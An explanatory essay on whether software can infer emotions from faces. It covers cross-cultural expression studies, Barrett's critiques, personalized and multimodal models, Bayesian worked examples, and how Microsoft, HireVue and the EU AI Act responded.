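Graded outputs also make disagreements look smaller. Cowen imagines two people from different cultures looking at the same face. One sees 55% anger and 45% sadness, and the other sees the reverse. If each has to choose one word, their answers differ completely, although they see nearly the same thing. Some of the cultural differences in labelling experiments may arise this way. This could hardly explain the Hadza results, though, since many participants described an action instead of an emotion.

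### Landmarks against pixels

The engineer would expect a network that uses the whole picture to beat one that uses landmarks. Recent tests suggest a modest advantage at most. *ARPGNet* (2025) compares four ways of dividing a face into regions and relating them to one another, using AFEW, a collection of short film clips:

| Method | Uses landmark coordinates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RA-UWML | No | 52.22% |
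| DDRGCN | Yes | 54.31% |
| Chang and colleagues | Yes | 55.61% |
| ARPGNet | No | 57.70% |

The best and the worst of the four methods both use no landmarks, so the table doesn't show that landmarks are a handicap. The two landmark methods use the coordinates to decide where to cut patches out of the picture, so their input also includes the skin. ARPGNet does show that a designer can leave out the landmark step and lose nothing. Leaving it out also removes a source of failure. *GLaRE* (2025), which presents a network built on landmark regions, notes that landmark detectors trained on real people often fail on cartoon faces.

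Some newer systems still use landmarks. *LaCoVL-FER* (2026) describes a network that uses them to guide its attention to particular regions, and adds knowledge about expressions from a model trained on images and text. When the network makes errors on two of its test datasets, it mainly confuses disgust with anger and fear with surprise. EMFACS also barely distinguishes fear from surprise.

These tests all use observers' labels or actors' roles. The best comparison based on what people said about themselves comes from the study that photographed people with depression through their phones. The network that analysed the whole photo had hardly better balanced accuracy than the model that used only 3D landmarks, and it made larger errors in predicting the depression score. Apparently, little of the extra information in the photos was about how depressed the person was.

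### Sixteen expressions in six million videos

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) worked with a team at Google, using a learned model to find out whether people in different parts of the world make similar faces in similar situations. They did not try to detect what anyone felt.

The researchers drew up a list of expressions, then had human raters, English speakers in India, search YouTube for clips likely to contain them. The raters watched clips of one to three seconds with one face highlighted, and chose every label that applied at any point. They received no training or definitions, because the researchers wanted to know how an ordinary person would interpret the face. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the raters made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 clips, or about one and a half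 per clip.

The network learned to predict these ratings. One part tracked the face through the clip, another extracted features from each frame, and an LSTM combined the frames. Of the 28 kinds of expression on the list, the researchers kept the 16 that the network predicted best, including amusement, awe, pain and triumph.

They then ran the network on three million public videos uploaded from mobile phones, which they thought more likely to show natural behaviour. A separate network used each video's title, description and pictures to identify what it was about, distinguishing 653 contexts such as weddings, fireworks and weight lifting. This second network might have recognized a wedding partly from the smiles, so the researchers repeated the analysis on another three million videos, identifying 1,953 contexts from the text alone. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker. Cowen attributes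 the difference to text being a less accurate guide to context.

For each of 12 world regions, the researchers calculated how strongly each expression went with each context. In region after region, amusement went with practical jokes, awe with fireworks and triumph with sport. To compare two regions, they correlated one region's whole set of associations with the other's, which is called a second-order correlation. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works:

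| Association | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Awe and fireworks | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Awe and practical jokes | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Amusement and fireworks | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Amusement and practical jokes | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.94. From comparisons like this, the researchers conclude that about 70% of the associations between expressions and contexts are shared across regions. Neighbouring regions tended to be more alike than distant ones. For example, Africa resembled the Middle East more than it resembled India. Each of the 16 expressions had distinct associations that held around the world.

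The 70% describes how much regions resemble one another. It does not mean that someone looking at a stranger's awed face could be 70% sure that there were fireworks. In the example, the regions agree almost perfectly even though every individual association is weak. A correlation of 0.12 means that the presence of fireworks accounts for only about 1% of the variation in awe. Halving every number in one column would leave the second-order correlation at 0.94.

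### The argument over who supplied the labels

When the study appeared, Lisa Feldman Barrett called its use of video and context "absolutely a step forward," but she has since criticized the study sharply in a long footnote. She objects more to the labels than to the network.

She objects that the researchers discarded many of the labels, either because the network predicted them poorly, because they overlapped with better ones, or because something irrelevant seemed to be driving them. Ratings of love, for example, depended on kissing, and ratings of ecstasy on closed eyes. Dropping labels that a network can't predict is reasonable if the aim is a good measuring instrument. But it means that sixteen is the number of expressions left after this selection, not the number of kinds humans have. Ekman's six were similarly the emotions whose photographs people matched consistently.

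Another objection is that raters saw the highlighted face within its scene, so they might have chosen "awe" because they could see fireworks overhead. The network would then learn to label that sort of face "awe", and the researchers would later find that awe goes with fireworks. Identifying contexts from text alone does not prevent this, since the scene would already have influenced the training labels. This may matter less than it seems, because the same network processed the videos from every region. Even if the raters' label were completely wrong, the finding that this face appears at fireworks in both Lagos and Lima would still hold. The similarity between regions is therefore better supported than the emotion labels. The network could still have been responding to something other than movement, such as coloured light on the skin.

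Barrett's strongest complaint is that the network applied the beliefs of one group of English speakers in India to the whole world, which she describes as ethnocentrism "embedded in code". The raters also had to choose emotion words, so they could label a face "angry" but not "scowling", as she writes in *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an opinion article in Scientific American.

In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this complaint. The researchers included Cowen and Keltner, as well as staff of the company Hume AI. They had 5,833 people in six countries imitate the expressions in 4,659 natural photographs and rate each one, in their own language, on 48 emotions and mental states. A neural network then learned to predict the ratings from the 423,193 imitations, so it could not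 use the original person's looks or surroundings. It found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning.

This largely answers the objection that the labels came from a single group. It answers the objection about the scene less well, because participants who imitated a face in a stadium photograph may have rated it with the stadium in mind. They also rated what the expression meant rather than how the person in the photograph felt.

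Barrett also suspects that the researchers' beliefs shaped the collection of clips. Raters who look for awe will find faces that look like awe, and will pass over people who laugh in anger or sob with happiness. She contrasts this with a study by Srinivasan and Martinez, who searched the internet in six languages and coded the muscle movements in more than seven million pictures. Only 35 facial configurations appeared in the results for all six languages, and none was a prescribed face from the traditional list. That search also started from emotion words, so it shared some of that bias. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Srinivasan and Martinez counted configurations that recurred in every language, while the study of clips measured how graded scores rose and fell with the situation.

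Barrett and her colleagues had earlier objected that canonical correlation analysis, which Cowen and Keltner used to count kinds of emotional experience, could only confirm what its users already assumed. Cowen and Keltner replied in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (2018) that the technique finds the number of dimensions from the data. Using it, they had found at least 27 dimensions in people's reports of what videos made them feel, with gradual transitions between emotions such as fear and disgust. They are right about the technique, which they used again in the study of sixteen expressions, but it can find dimensions only among the answers that participants were able to give.

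Barrett and Cowen agree that the network does not detect felt emotion. Barrett points out that nobody could check the labels against the state of the people in the videos, so a scowl might have meant anger, concentration or gas. Cowen told Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". He added that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed the paper for the journal, also said that the expressions are not a readout of emotion or intention.

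The study therefore gives good evidence that people's expressions vary with the social situation in similar ways around the world. This counts against any theory that facial expressions are mostly local custom, but it doesn't favour inner feelings over social signals as the cause. Wedding guests may smile because they are happy or because smiling is how one greets the bride's parents, and either behaviour could be universal.

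Researchers can train and test a network on self-reports instead. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared faces with reported feelings, and found the 12 dimensions mentioned earlier. To describe these in terms of muscles, the researchers used a second network that estimated 31 action units and five other features, such as a hand over the face. It analysed one frame per second and averaged the results over each video, so this part of the analysis discarded the timing. In *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* (2025), models that used action units were better at predicting how pleasant people felt than how excited they felt. This fits the older evidence from electrodes, which also picked up pleasantness best.

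### Fitting a model to one person

A face may be a poor guide to feelings across people but a better one within a single person. Suppose Maya presses her lips together in 16 of 20 moments when she is annoyed and in four of 20 when she is not. Her brother Tom presses his in four of 20 annoyed moments and in 16 of 20 others, usually when he is thinking. In their pooled data, pressed lips appear in 20 of 40 annoyed moments and 20 of 40 others, so a program trained on that data could not use them to detect annoyance. A program fitted to either person alone would be right 80% of the time.

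The critics and the engineer most clearly want the same thing in research of this kind. Barrett and colleagues recommend that scientists record individuals in many situations and at different times of day, measuring posture, voice and bodily changes as well as the face, to learn each person's own repertoire. The people recorded could then annotate their videos with ratings of how they had felt.

The results so far are preliminary. Kargarandehkordi, Kaisti and Washington (2024), in *Personalization of Affective Models Using Classical Machine Learning*, fitted separate models to ten people, using 51 features from each video frame. The most useful features differed from person to person, but with so few people and so many features, many of them probably related, some differences in the rankings would arise by chance. The researchers trained each model on earlier frames of a video and tested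 it on later ones. This keeps later frames out of the training data, but a person's posture and lighting change little within one recording, so a model could do well by relying on them. Testing on video from a different day would make that harder.

A newer approach starts with a general model and adjusts it to each person while it is in use. *CLIP-AUTT* (2026) presents a method that does this using descriptions of action units. On StressID, a collection of videos for studying stress, the method averaged 80.8% accuracy across ten people, compared with 69.7 to 75.9% for six other adaptation methods. Its accuracy ranged from 54.6% for one person to 100% for two, and all six other methods did better for one person.

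The averages also appear to rest on little data. Nine of the ten individual scores are multiples of one-eleventh (90.9% is 10 out of 11, and 54.6% is 6 out of 11), which is what we would expect if each person contributed 11 videos. In that case, the lead of 4.9 percentage points over the best rival amounts to about five videos out of 110. The comparison also covers only ways of adapting a model, so it doesn't measure how much adaptation improves on a good general model.

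*Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* makes the comparison with a general model directly, although for behavioural data rather than faces. Models that allowed predictions to differ between people did better than one that treated everyone alike. Those that learned only from one person's own data had the smallest errors of all, but in some tests they explained less than nothing. The usual measure of explained variation is

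R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² ÷ Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a person's rating, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average rating. If a student rates her stress at 60, 62, 64 and 62 on four days, always guessing 62 gives an R² of 0. A model that is two points out every day gives 1 − 16 ÷ 8, or −1. Its errors are tiny beside those of a general model that is ten points out, because it has learned roughly how stressed she usually is. But it is worse than useless for telling her good days from her bad ones.

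In the remote recordings of people with depressive symptoms, too, most of the improvement came from knowing each person's usual score, and facial data added almost nothing. Few researchers have recorded individuals long enough to find out whether a face model fitted to one person could do better.

A personal model also needs the person's help. A woman who wants to track her irritability could rate herself several times a day for a month while her phone films her. A traveller in a border queue has provided no such ratings, and if he is hiding something, he has no reason to give honest ones.

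## Adding voice, words, pulse and situation

A personal model needs weeks of ratings from the person it monitors. Without them, engineers can still give the software more information by adding the person's words, tone of voice and heart rate, and what has just happened to them. Engineers call software that combines several kinds of signal multimodal. Much of it now runs on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Critics have little reason to object to this in principle, since they have long argued that a face means little without its context.

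### One scowl in two situations

The earlier calculations assumed that 20% of angry people scowl and 5% of everyone else does, which makes a scowl four times as likely in an angry person. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

odds of anger after seeing the scowl = 4 × odds of anger before seeing it

Suppose a man scowls when he finds that someone has scraped his parked car, a situation in which 60% of people would be angry. An hour later he makes the same scowl while doing a crossword, when only 2% of people would be angry.

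| Probability that he is angry | Scraped car | Crossword |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone looks at his face | 60% | 2% |
| If he scowls | 86% | 8% |
| If he does not scowl | 56% | 2% |

An ambiguous scowl becomes fairly good evidence of anger once we know about the car, but most of the evidence comes from the car itself. Even without a scowl, the man beside it is seven times as likely to be angry as the man scowling at his crossword.

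Suppose a program has to answer "angry" or "not angry" for 100 people in each situation. Its best policy is to answer "angry" for everyone beside a scraped car and "not angry" for everyone with a crossword, because a scowl or its absence never moves the probability of anger across 50%. It would be right 158 times out of 200, or 79% of the time, without using their faces. A company could still sell it as a system that analyses faces in context and accurately report the 79%.

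The face matters more when the situation alone doesn't show whether someone is angry. If half the people in a situation are angry, looking for scowls raises the program's accuracy from 50% to 57.5%. The situation can also change how often people scowl. If 20% of calm people scowl over a difficult crossword, a scowl there is no evidence of anger.

### Combining the signals

Odds make it easy to add further signals. Suppose 10% of the people in a bar are angry, and a scowl and a raised voice are each four times as likely in an angry person as in anyone else. A scowl raises the odds of anger from 1:9 to 4:9 (31%), and a raised voice raises them again to 16:9 (64%). Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the two signals are independent, both among angry people and among everyone else. In a noisy bar, people may shout and scowl because they can't hear each other. If everyone who scowls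 also shouts, the probability of anger stays at 31% after the raised voice is added.

Han and Gratch (2025), in *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, tested whether people combine a face and a situation in this way. They used 100 seven-second videos of people playing a game for lottery tickets. In each round, two players choose whether to split a pot or try to steal it, and a player who steals from a partner who chose to split takes everything. Each video shows a player's face on learning the result. Some annotators saw only the face, some read only what had happened, and some had both. A formula called Bayesian cue integration predicts the combined judgement from the other two:

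p(emotion | face, situation) ∝ p(emotion | face) × p(emotion | situation) ÷ p(emotion)

Both judgements already include the base rate, so the formula divides by it to avoid counting it twice. The formula's predictions of how positive or negative the player seemed correlated at 0.74 with the annotators' combined judgements. When Han and Gratch gave more weight to faces that moved a lot, the correlation rose to 0.87. For the most expressive faces, 82% of the combined judgements were closer to what people saw in the face alone than to what they expected from the situation.

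So a big smile tends to override what observers know about the situation. A program that copies this habit will predict observers' judgments better, but it may be worse at detecting what players feel if some of them grin when a partner cheats them. Han and Gratch studied only perceived emotion, and they suggest comparing it with self-reports next.

They also gave four frames from each video to GPT-4o mini, a small vision-language model. Its estimates from the face alone correlated at 0.20 with the judgements of annotators who had both the face and the situation. When the model also knew the result of the round, the correlation rose to 0.58. There were only four possible results, and Han and Gratch don't report how well the model would have done from the result alone, so we don't know how much the face contributed to the 0.58.

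Many newer systems combine the signals without first judging each one separately. *Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines a design in which software converts the words, sound and picture into blocks of numbers that a language model can process as one sequence. During training, the model learns how to weigh the signals, so nobody writes a formula for it. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) suggests that the result is often close to the odds calculation. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum of the model's prior preference, the evidence from the text and the evidence from the image. The paper also allows for systematic deviations from that sum. It studies conflicts between text and images in general, not emotion.

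### How much the face adds

Researchers can measure what a face contributes by hiding it and seeing how much worse a model does, which is called ablation. An influential early test, *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), instead added faces to written stories. It used 1,280 questions about invented people such as Amy, who is applying to two colleges. Some questions described which college Amy wanted, whether she thought she could influence the decision and which college accepted her, then asked how she felt. Others gave her emotion and asked what had happened. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 chose the most popular human answer about as often as individual participants did. Adding a picture of the character's face raised the models' agreement with that answer by 8.9 percentage points.

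The design favoured the face, however. The researchers generated each picture from the emotion they had assigned to the character, using a fixed set of action units, and told the models that it showed "the expression that the person in the story feels". A frustrated character therefore always made the frustrated face, whereas in experiments with real people the full expected face appeared 13% of the time on average. Even so, seeing a face lowered Claude's agreement with the popular answer from 87% to 73% on one set of questions about what had happened.

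Amy also has no feelings to check the answers against. Gandhi and colleagues first used appraisal theory to assign emotions, but in one set of stories, participants agreed with the majority 69% of the time and with the theory's label only 41%. The researchers sensibly scored the models against the majority, so this tests whether models share people's beliefs about emotion.

Newer tests use recordings of real people and actors. Wang and colleagues collected 620 clips in which the words are misleading, such as a speaker saying sarcastically that there is nowhere they would rather be. The models had to classify what the speaker was expressing as positive or negative. None was right more than 32.7% of the time, although guessing would give 50%. Three vision-language models did far better with the muted video alone, and adding the transcript lowered their accuracy by 46 to 53 percentage points.

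The face clearly contained useful information, but the models did not use it once they had the words. The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary conversation, because the researchers kept only clips whose transcripts had misled most of a panel of four language models. They also collected 280 clips in which the words were right and a striking expression or gesture was misleading, and the same models were right on 90 to 99% of these. High accuracy on the sarcastic clips would not show that a model was using the face either, because a program that reads only the words and gives the opposite answer gets 94.4% of them right, though it gets only 0.7% of the 280 other clips right.

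Wang and colleagues also trained their own model on such recordings. When the words were misleading but the face or voice was not, the model was right 17 to 59% of the time, depending on the collection. When they hid the words, the same model got 63 to 87% of those cases right. They then trained it to judge each signal separately and left out the combined answer as a training target whenever the signals disagreed. This helped only a little. Of the sarcastic and similar clips that the model got right without the words, it got 30.1% wrong when the words were added, compared with 32.2% before. All the models in these tests were small by current standards, and larger ones may weigh the signals better.

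Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, tested seven more recent commercial and open models on 2,000 video clips, some with the face degraded or the picture or sound removed. The models chose among seven emotion words. These are some of their accuracies:

| Model | Everything present | Facial detail degraded | No picture | No sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.1% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
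| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 51.1% | 48.7% | 41.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 48.1% | 44.9% | 42.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.1% | 24.7% | 50.0% | 31.8% |

The groups of clips in the table differ in size, so the columns must cover different clips, and some may be easier. That could explain why Gemini scores almost as well without the picture and GPT-5 mini scores much better without it. Jia and colleagues conclude that posture and surroundings make up for a degraded face. That is plausible, but to establish it they would have to show each model the same clips with and without the face.

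*CLEAR* (2026) reports an ablation of this kind on recorded conversations. Removing the earlier dialogue lowered the model's performance most, but removing the face images or voice descriptions also lowered it somewhat. The face therefore adds some information even when a model is given what people have said.

Disagreement between signals can be informative. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models that process speech made more errors when the words and the tone of voice conflicted. Simpler classifiers trained for the task did not, and the conflict may even have helped them. The errors therefore come at least partly from how the language models use the signals.

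These results also count against the popular claim that faces convey 55% of emotion, voices 38% and words 7%, which Wang and Zhou (2026) repeat in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*. How much each signal contributes depends on the clip. For example, words may be enough to identify the emotion in a plain complaint but are nearly useless when the speaker is being sarcastic.

### Watching people work with a robot

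*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (May 2026) compares a model's descriptions of emotion with observers' descriptions in one experiment and with people's own reports in another. The first experiment used 36 videos of people building and painting a bird feeder while a robot handed them things. Sixty observers described in a sentence or two what emotions the person was expressing, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same question.

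To compare two descriptions, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. Gemini's average score was 0.860, which doesn't mean it was right 86% of the time. A much cruder system, which combined an emotion word from the face with a list of visible objects, scored 0.771 with output such as "neutral person, scissors, chair". The scale's useful range therefore seems narrow.

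The researchers also made Gemini answer in the cruder system's format, with one emotion word and up to four people or objects. Its emotion words alone scored 0.808 and the older face reader's scored 0.799, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini's lists of objects were significantly better. Its advantage therefore came mostly from recognizing what was in the scene and describing it in sentences ("focused on the task"), and it showed no clear sign of reading faces better.

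In the second experiment, 40 people filled bags with sweets that a robot brought them. In two of the three rounds, the robot deliberately stopped too far away. Gemini described each person's reaction from a short video, and participants wrote down what they were feeling after each delivery attempt. The average similarity between Gemini's descriptions and the participants' own accounts was 0.693.

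The researchers think the lower score probably reflects the difference between how people look and how they feel. They caution that the two experiments used different tasks, and that participants wrote their reports after the handover and may have misremembered or rationalized their first reaction. Gemini and the observers also described what someone was expressing, while the participants described their own feelings, and people may use different words for the two even when they agree. Comparing each participant's report with Gemini's description of somebody else would be a useful check. If those mismatched pairs also scored about 0.69, Gemini's descriptions would contain almost nothing specific to the individual.

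The robot used the descriptions to adapt its apology, for instance by complimenting someone on her laugh. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred this to a fixed apology. But Gemini's descriptions matched what those 31 reported only slightly better than what the other nine reported (0.697 against 0.678, not a significant difference). The researchers add that most people without experience of robots found the apology sincere even when the robot had misread them. Customers could therefore be satisfied with a company's system even if it hadn't detected their feelings.

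### What viewers saw and what they felt

A study of eye movements separates perceived and felt emotion within the same people. Seikavandi, Fimland and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection*, showed 73 people 84 short clips of actors speaking with an assigned emotion. After each clip, viewers rated how positive or negative the actor seemed and how positive or negative they felt themselves. The researchers sorted the ratings into low, medium and high, and trained models to predict the category. The scores are F1 averaged over the three categories, for which random guessing gives at most about 0.33:

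| What the model used | How the actor seemed | How the viewer felt |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Eye movements and the viewer's personality | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| The actor's assigned emotion | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Eye movements and the assigned emotion | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Eye movements alone were almost useless here. Most of the accuracy came from knowing what the actor was supposed to express, which is information a shop or an airport doesn't have about the people it films.

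Personality scores seemed to help most in predicting the viewers' own feelings, but the same viewers could appear in both the training and the test data. Five personality scores are almost enough to identify one person among 73, so these models, like some of the depression models, may have linked the scores to individual viewers and predicted their usual answers. The researchers added small random changes to the scores to discourage this, but they did not test the models on new people.

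In this study, "felt" emotion means what the viewer felt, and nobody measured what the actors felt. The study is therefore good evidence that perceived and felt emotion can require different predictors, but it provides no evidence about whether software can detect a speaker's feelings.

### What a pulse can add

Designers often add the pulse because a racing heart seems harder to fake than a smile. If each emotion category had its own bodily pattern, a camera that measured the pulse through the skin would capture part of it. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) looked for such patterns in 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions in healthy adults and measured heart rate, blood pressure, sweating, breathing and similar responses.

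They found that emotion does affect the body. On average, 59.4% of the measures increased across the emotion categories. But the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one category from another, and responses within a category varied widely. For about half of the effects, sampling error could not explain a moderate or large share of the variation. How researchers induced the emotion, for example with films or imagination, explained little of that variation.

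Three experiments in their collection illustrate the problem. The numbers are effect sizes for heart rate, and a larger number means a larger increase.

| Emotion | 1980 experiment | 1990 experiment | 2009 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.64 | 0.86 | −0.07 |
| Fear | 1.62 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Sadness | 1.29 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Happiness | 1.08 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Disgust | not included | 0.07 | not included |

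In the 1990 experiment, heart rate rose far less in disgust than in anger, which could support the idea that emotions have distinct bodily patterns. But heart rate changes in anger and fear were almost identical within each experiment, and the response to anger differed greatly between experiments.

Lisa Feldman Barrett co-wrote the analysis, and its favoured explanation follows her theory, which holds that the body prepares for what a person is about to do. Someone who shouts in anger therefore needs a different bodily response from someone who freezes. Those who believe each emotion has a distinct bodily pattern can still argue that laboratory emotions are too weak to produce it. But until someone finds such patterns in stronger emotions, designers have no known patterns to program into a system.

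A pulse read by camera can support a statement about the heart if the measurement is accurate. If the system also has the person's resting rate, it can report that their heart is beating 20 beats a minute faster than usual. With evidence that they have been sitting still, it may be reasonable to say that they are more aroused than usual, though coffee or a fever could also raise their pulse. A police officer can't tell from a suspect's pulse whether they are angry or afraid. If both states raise the pulse equally, it doesn't change the odds between them, and the answer depends entirely on other information.

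Bodily signals are more useful when the other available information is good, as in the driving simulator, where the researchers knew the car was braking for a pedestrian.

### Which objections richer input answers

Adding context addresses the objection that emotion recognition treats every scowl alike. A model given information about the situation, such as a scraped car, can interpret the same face differently and use a base rate that suits the situation instead of one from a laboratory. It can also output "focused" or "relieved" rather than choose from six or seven words. Anyone who objected only to fixed labels and to judging faces without context should accept that such a model is an improvement.

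It still needs a realistic base rate. A language model has probably learned from text how people usually react to losing a job. It can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how a thousand people would react to redundancy, but it may be wrong about a woman who was hoping for a redundancy payment so she could open a café. If she tells the model this, it can correct its estimate, but it is then relying on her words.

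Extra input also doesn't provide an independent measure of what anyone feels. However many sensors a system has, its designers still have to test it against self-reports or observers' opinions. As a possible remedy, El-Tawil and colleagues trained their models further on the IEMOCAP actors' self-reports and tested them on the MuSE speakers. For how positive or negative the speakers felt, the sound model's CCC fell from 0.26 to 0.04, while one of the language models improved slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34. For how calm or excited they felt, no model exceeded 0.13.

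El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the sound model's failure to the difference between acted and natural speech. The failure also shows poor transfer to new people and settings, a problem that adding more signals does not fix. *Expert-Guided Multimodal Fusion for Unified Emotion and Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that further training improved a model's results by 0.74 to 1.40% on English datasets but worsened them on Chinese ones. The paper suggests that the underlying language model had learned mainly from English. Systems that use the situation must also account for how different people interpret it, since a bank clerk who uses a customer's first name may please one person and offend another.

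Adding signals also leaves existing shortcuts in place and creates new ones. A model may appear to read faces when it is relying on the transcript, the objects in the room or the identity of the speaker. Accuracy from these sources can be useful. An airline may want to know that a passenger is furious, even if its software recognizes this from his complaint. But this accuracy doesn't show that the software can read his face, and it would not carry over to a silent passenger in a queue. Before buying the camera, the airline should ask how much accuracy falls when the supplier removes the face from the input and keeps everything else.

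Deliberate masking is harder still. Suppose a woman congratulates the colleague who got the job she wanted. From the situation alone, a model might give odds of 3:1 that she is disappointed. Suppose it has also learned that smiles and kind words are each four times as likely from someone who is pleased. If it treats them as independent evidence, the odds of disappointment fall to 3:16, or about 16%. But if disappointed colleagues smile and say kind things just as often as pleased ones, neither signal is evidence of how she feels, and the probability of disappointment should stay at 75%. The extra input has made the model less accurate and also more confident, since it is now about 84% sure she is pleased, when before it was 75% sure she was disappointed.

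Some designers hope to catch people like her by looking for conflicting signals, such as a smile with a flat voice. Wang and Zhou point out that such a conflict doesn't establish concealment, because it can also come from mixed emotions, personal style or context, and that concealment may not produce an obvious conflict. They propose a collection of recordings that labels expressed emotion, inner emotion and concealment separately, with participants' reports or the design of the experiment as evidence for the last two. Editing a sad face to look neutral would not provide an example of concealment, since the person in the video never hid anything. Wang and Zhou have published the plan but no results. If they ask volunteers to hide their feelings, they will also need to test whether people hide them in the same way when they have something to lose.

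## How companies and lawmakers have used the critique

Microsoft once told programmers that particular facial expressions communicate emotions in every culture. In June 2022 it stopped offering to infer emotions from faces, for reasons similar to the psychologists'. HireVue, an American company that sells software for scoring video job interviews, had already stopped analysing candidates' faces, mainly because this added little to its predictions. The European Union went further and wrote part of the critique into law. Its ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not border checks, where the evidence for reading faces is weakest.

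### Microsoft withdraws the label and keeps the landmarks

Microsoft (2022) announced the change together with a new version of its internal rules for building AI. It explained that experts do not agree on what an emotion is, and that inferences from faces do not generalize well across uses, regions and groups of people. It also mentioned privacy. The point about regions and groups is the criterion that Barrett and colleagues call generalizability. Microsoft did not cite low reliability or specificity, which are harder to fix. A company might improve generalizability by collecting faces from more countries, but more training data would not change how often angry people scowl.

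New customers lost the feature on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. In a companion post for users of its cloud services, Microsoft said it would remove emotional states, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. Anyone could still get facial landmarks and head position from the service without applying for permission. A customer could therefore calculate the width of a mouth from the coordinates of its corners and label the result "happy", making the psychological claim that Microsoft had stopped supplying.

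The smile is an odd item on the list because it is a visible movement that anyone can check against the picture. Microsoft said it worried that the whole group of attributes could be misused, such as to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. A shop that scores its staff on smiling could misuse even a perfectly accurate smile detector.

Microsoft made an exception for accessibility and kept the retired capabilities in products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The scientific objection still applies, but the app can give a blind user something like the impression, right or wrong, that a sighted person gets from a friend's face. That would justify the description "she looks happy" but not the claim that she is happy.

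The Emotional AI Lab, a research group, thought the withdrawal was narrower than it sounded. Its *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the withdrawal applied only to the Azure Face service. For every other system that claims to infer emotions, whether from faces or anything else, Microsoft promised careful analysis, which is a much weaker commitment.

### What the face added to a job interview

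HireVue's software records candidates as they answer a standard set of questions and play short games, then scores them. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes one use, in hiring people early in their careers. The software scored candidates in eight areas, including communication, adaptability and willingness to learn. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. In some of HireVue's models, a candidate's facial movements could affect the score.

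The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. EPIC argued that the company's tools, which HireVue said could measure "emotional intelligence", were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

In January 2021 HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), announced in *Industry leadership* that the company would no longer use visual analysis. She said that for most jobs, visual data had far less to do with job performance than the rest of the assessment did, and that language-analysis software had improved so much that non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power. She told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer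 contact. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, told Kahn that this contribution wasn't worth having, given people's concerns about bias.

Buyers of multimodal systems need comparisons like this one, but the figures are rough. They cover non-verbal data in general, so the face alone may have contributed less. Neither Zuloaga nor Kahn explains what "predictive power" measures, so readers can't convert 0.25% into a number of better hires. A company giving up a controversial feature also has some reason to describe the loss as small.

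HireVue's decision supports the psychological critique less than it may appear to. The company wanted to predict performance at work, which a model can do without identifying emotions. If candidates who moved their faces a lot had sold more insurance, HireVue could have used that fact without knowing what any of them felt. The company's own data ruled out this approach, which would have been compatible with Barrett and colleagues' review.

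The people ORCAA consulted raised other worries about the visual features. Candidates might dislike having a machine watch their faces, and the software might send people with head or face coverings to human review more often, with unclear effects on their chances. ORCAA also found that the models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests. For the interview, this limited check of accuracy again measured only agreement with observers.

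HireVue removed facial analysis gradually. According to ORCAA's December 2020 report, the company was leaving visual features out of new models and removing them from old ones as each came up for annual review. Some candidates may therefore have had their faces scored after the company had decided to stop. ORCAA accepted HireVue's account of its progress without checking it.

### What the EU's AI Act counts as emotion recognition

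The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) include faces, voices, gait, heartbeats and the way a person types in biometric data, but not the content of a written text.

Defining emotions and intentions together could encourage the belief that a machine that can detect one can detect the other. But it also helps regulators, since a company can't escape the rules by renaming its anger detector a threat detector. The Commission also warns against evading the rules by calling an emotion an "attitude". The Act's definition doesn't mention moods, but the Commission reads "emotions" broadly and treats software meant to detect burnout or depression among staff as prohibited.

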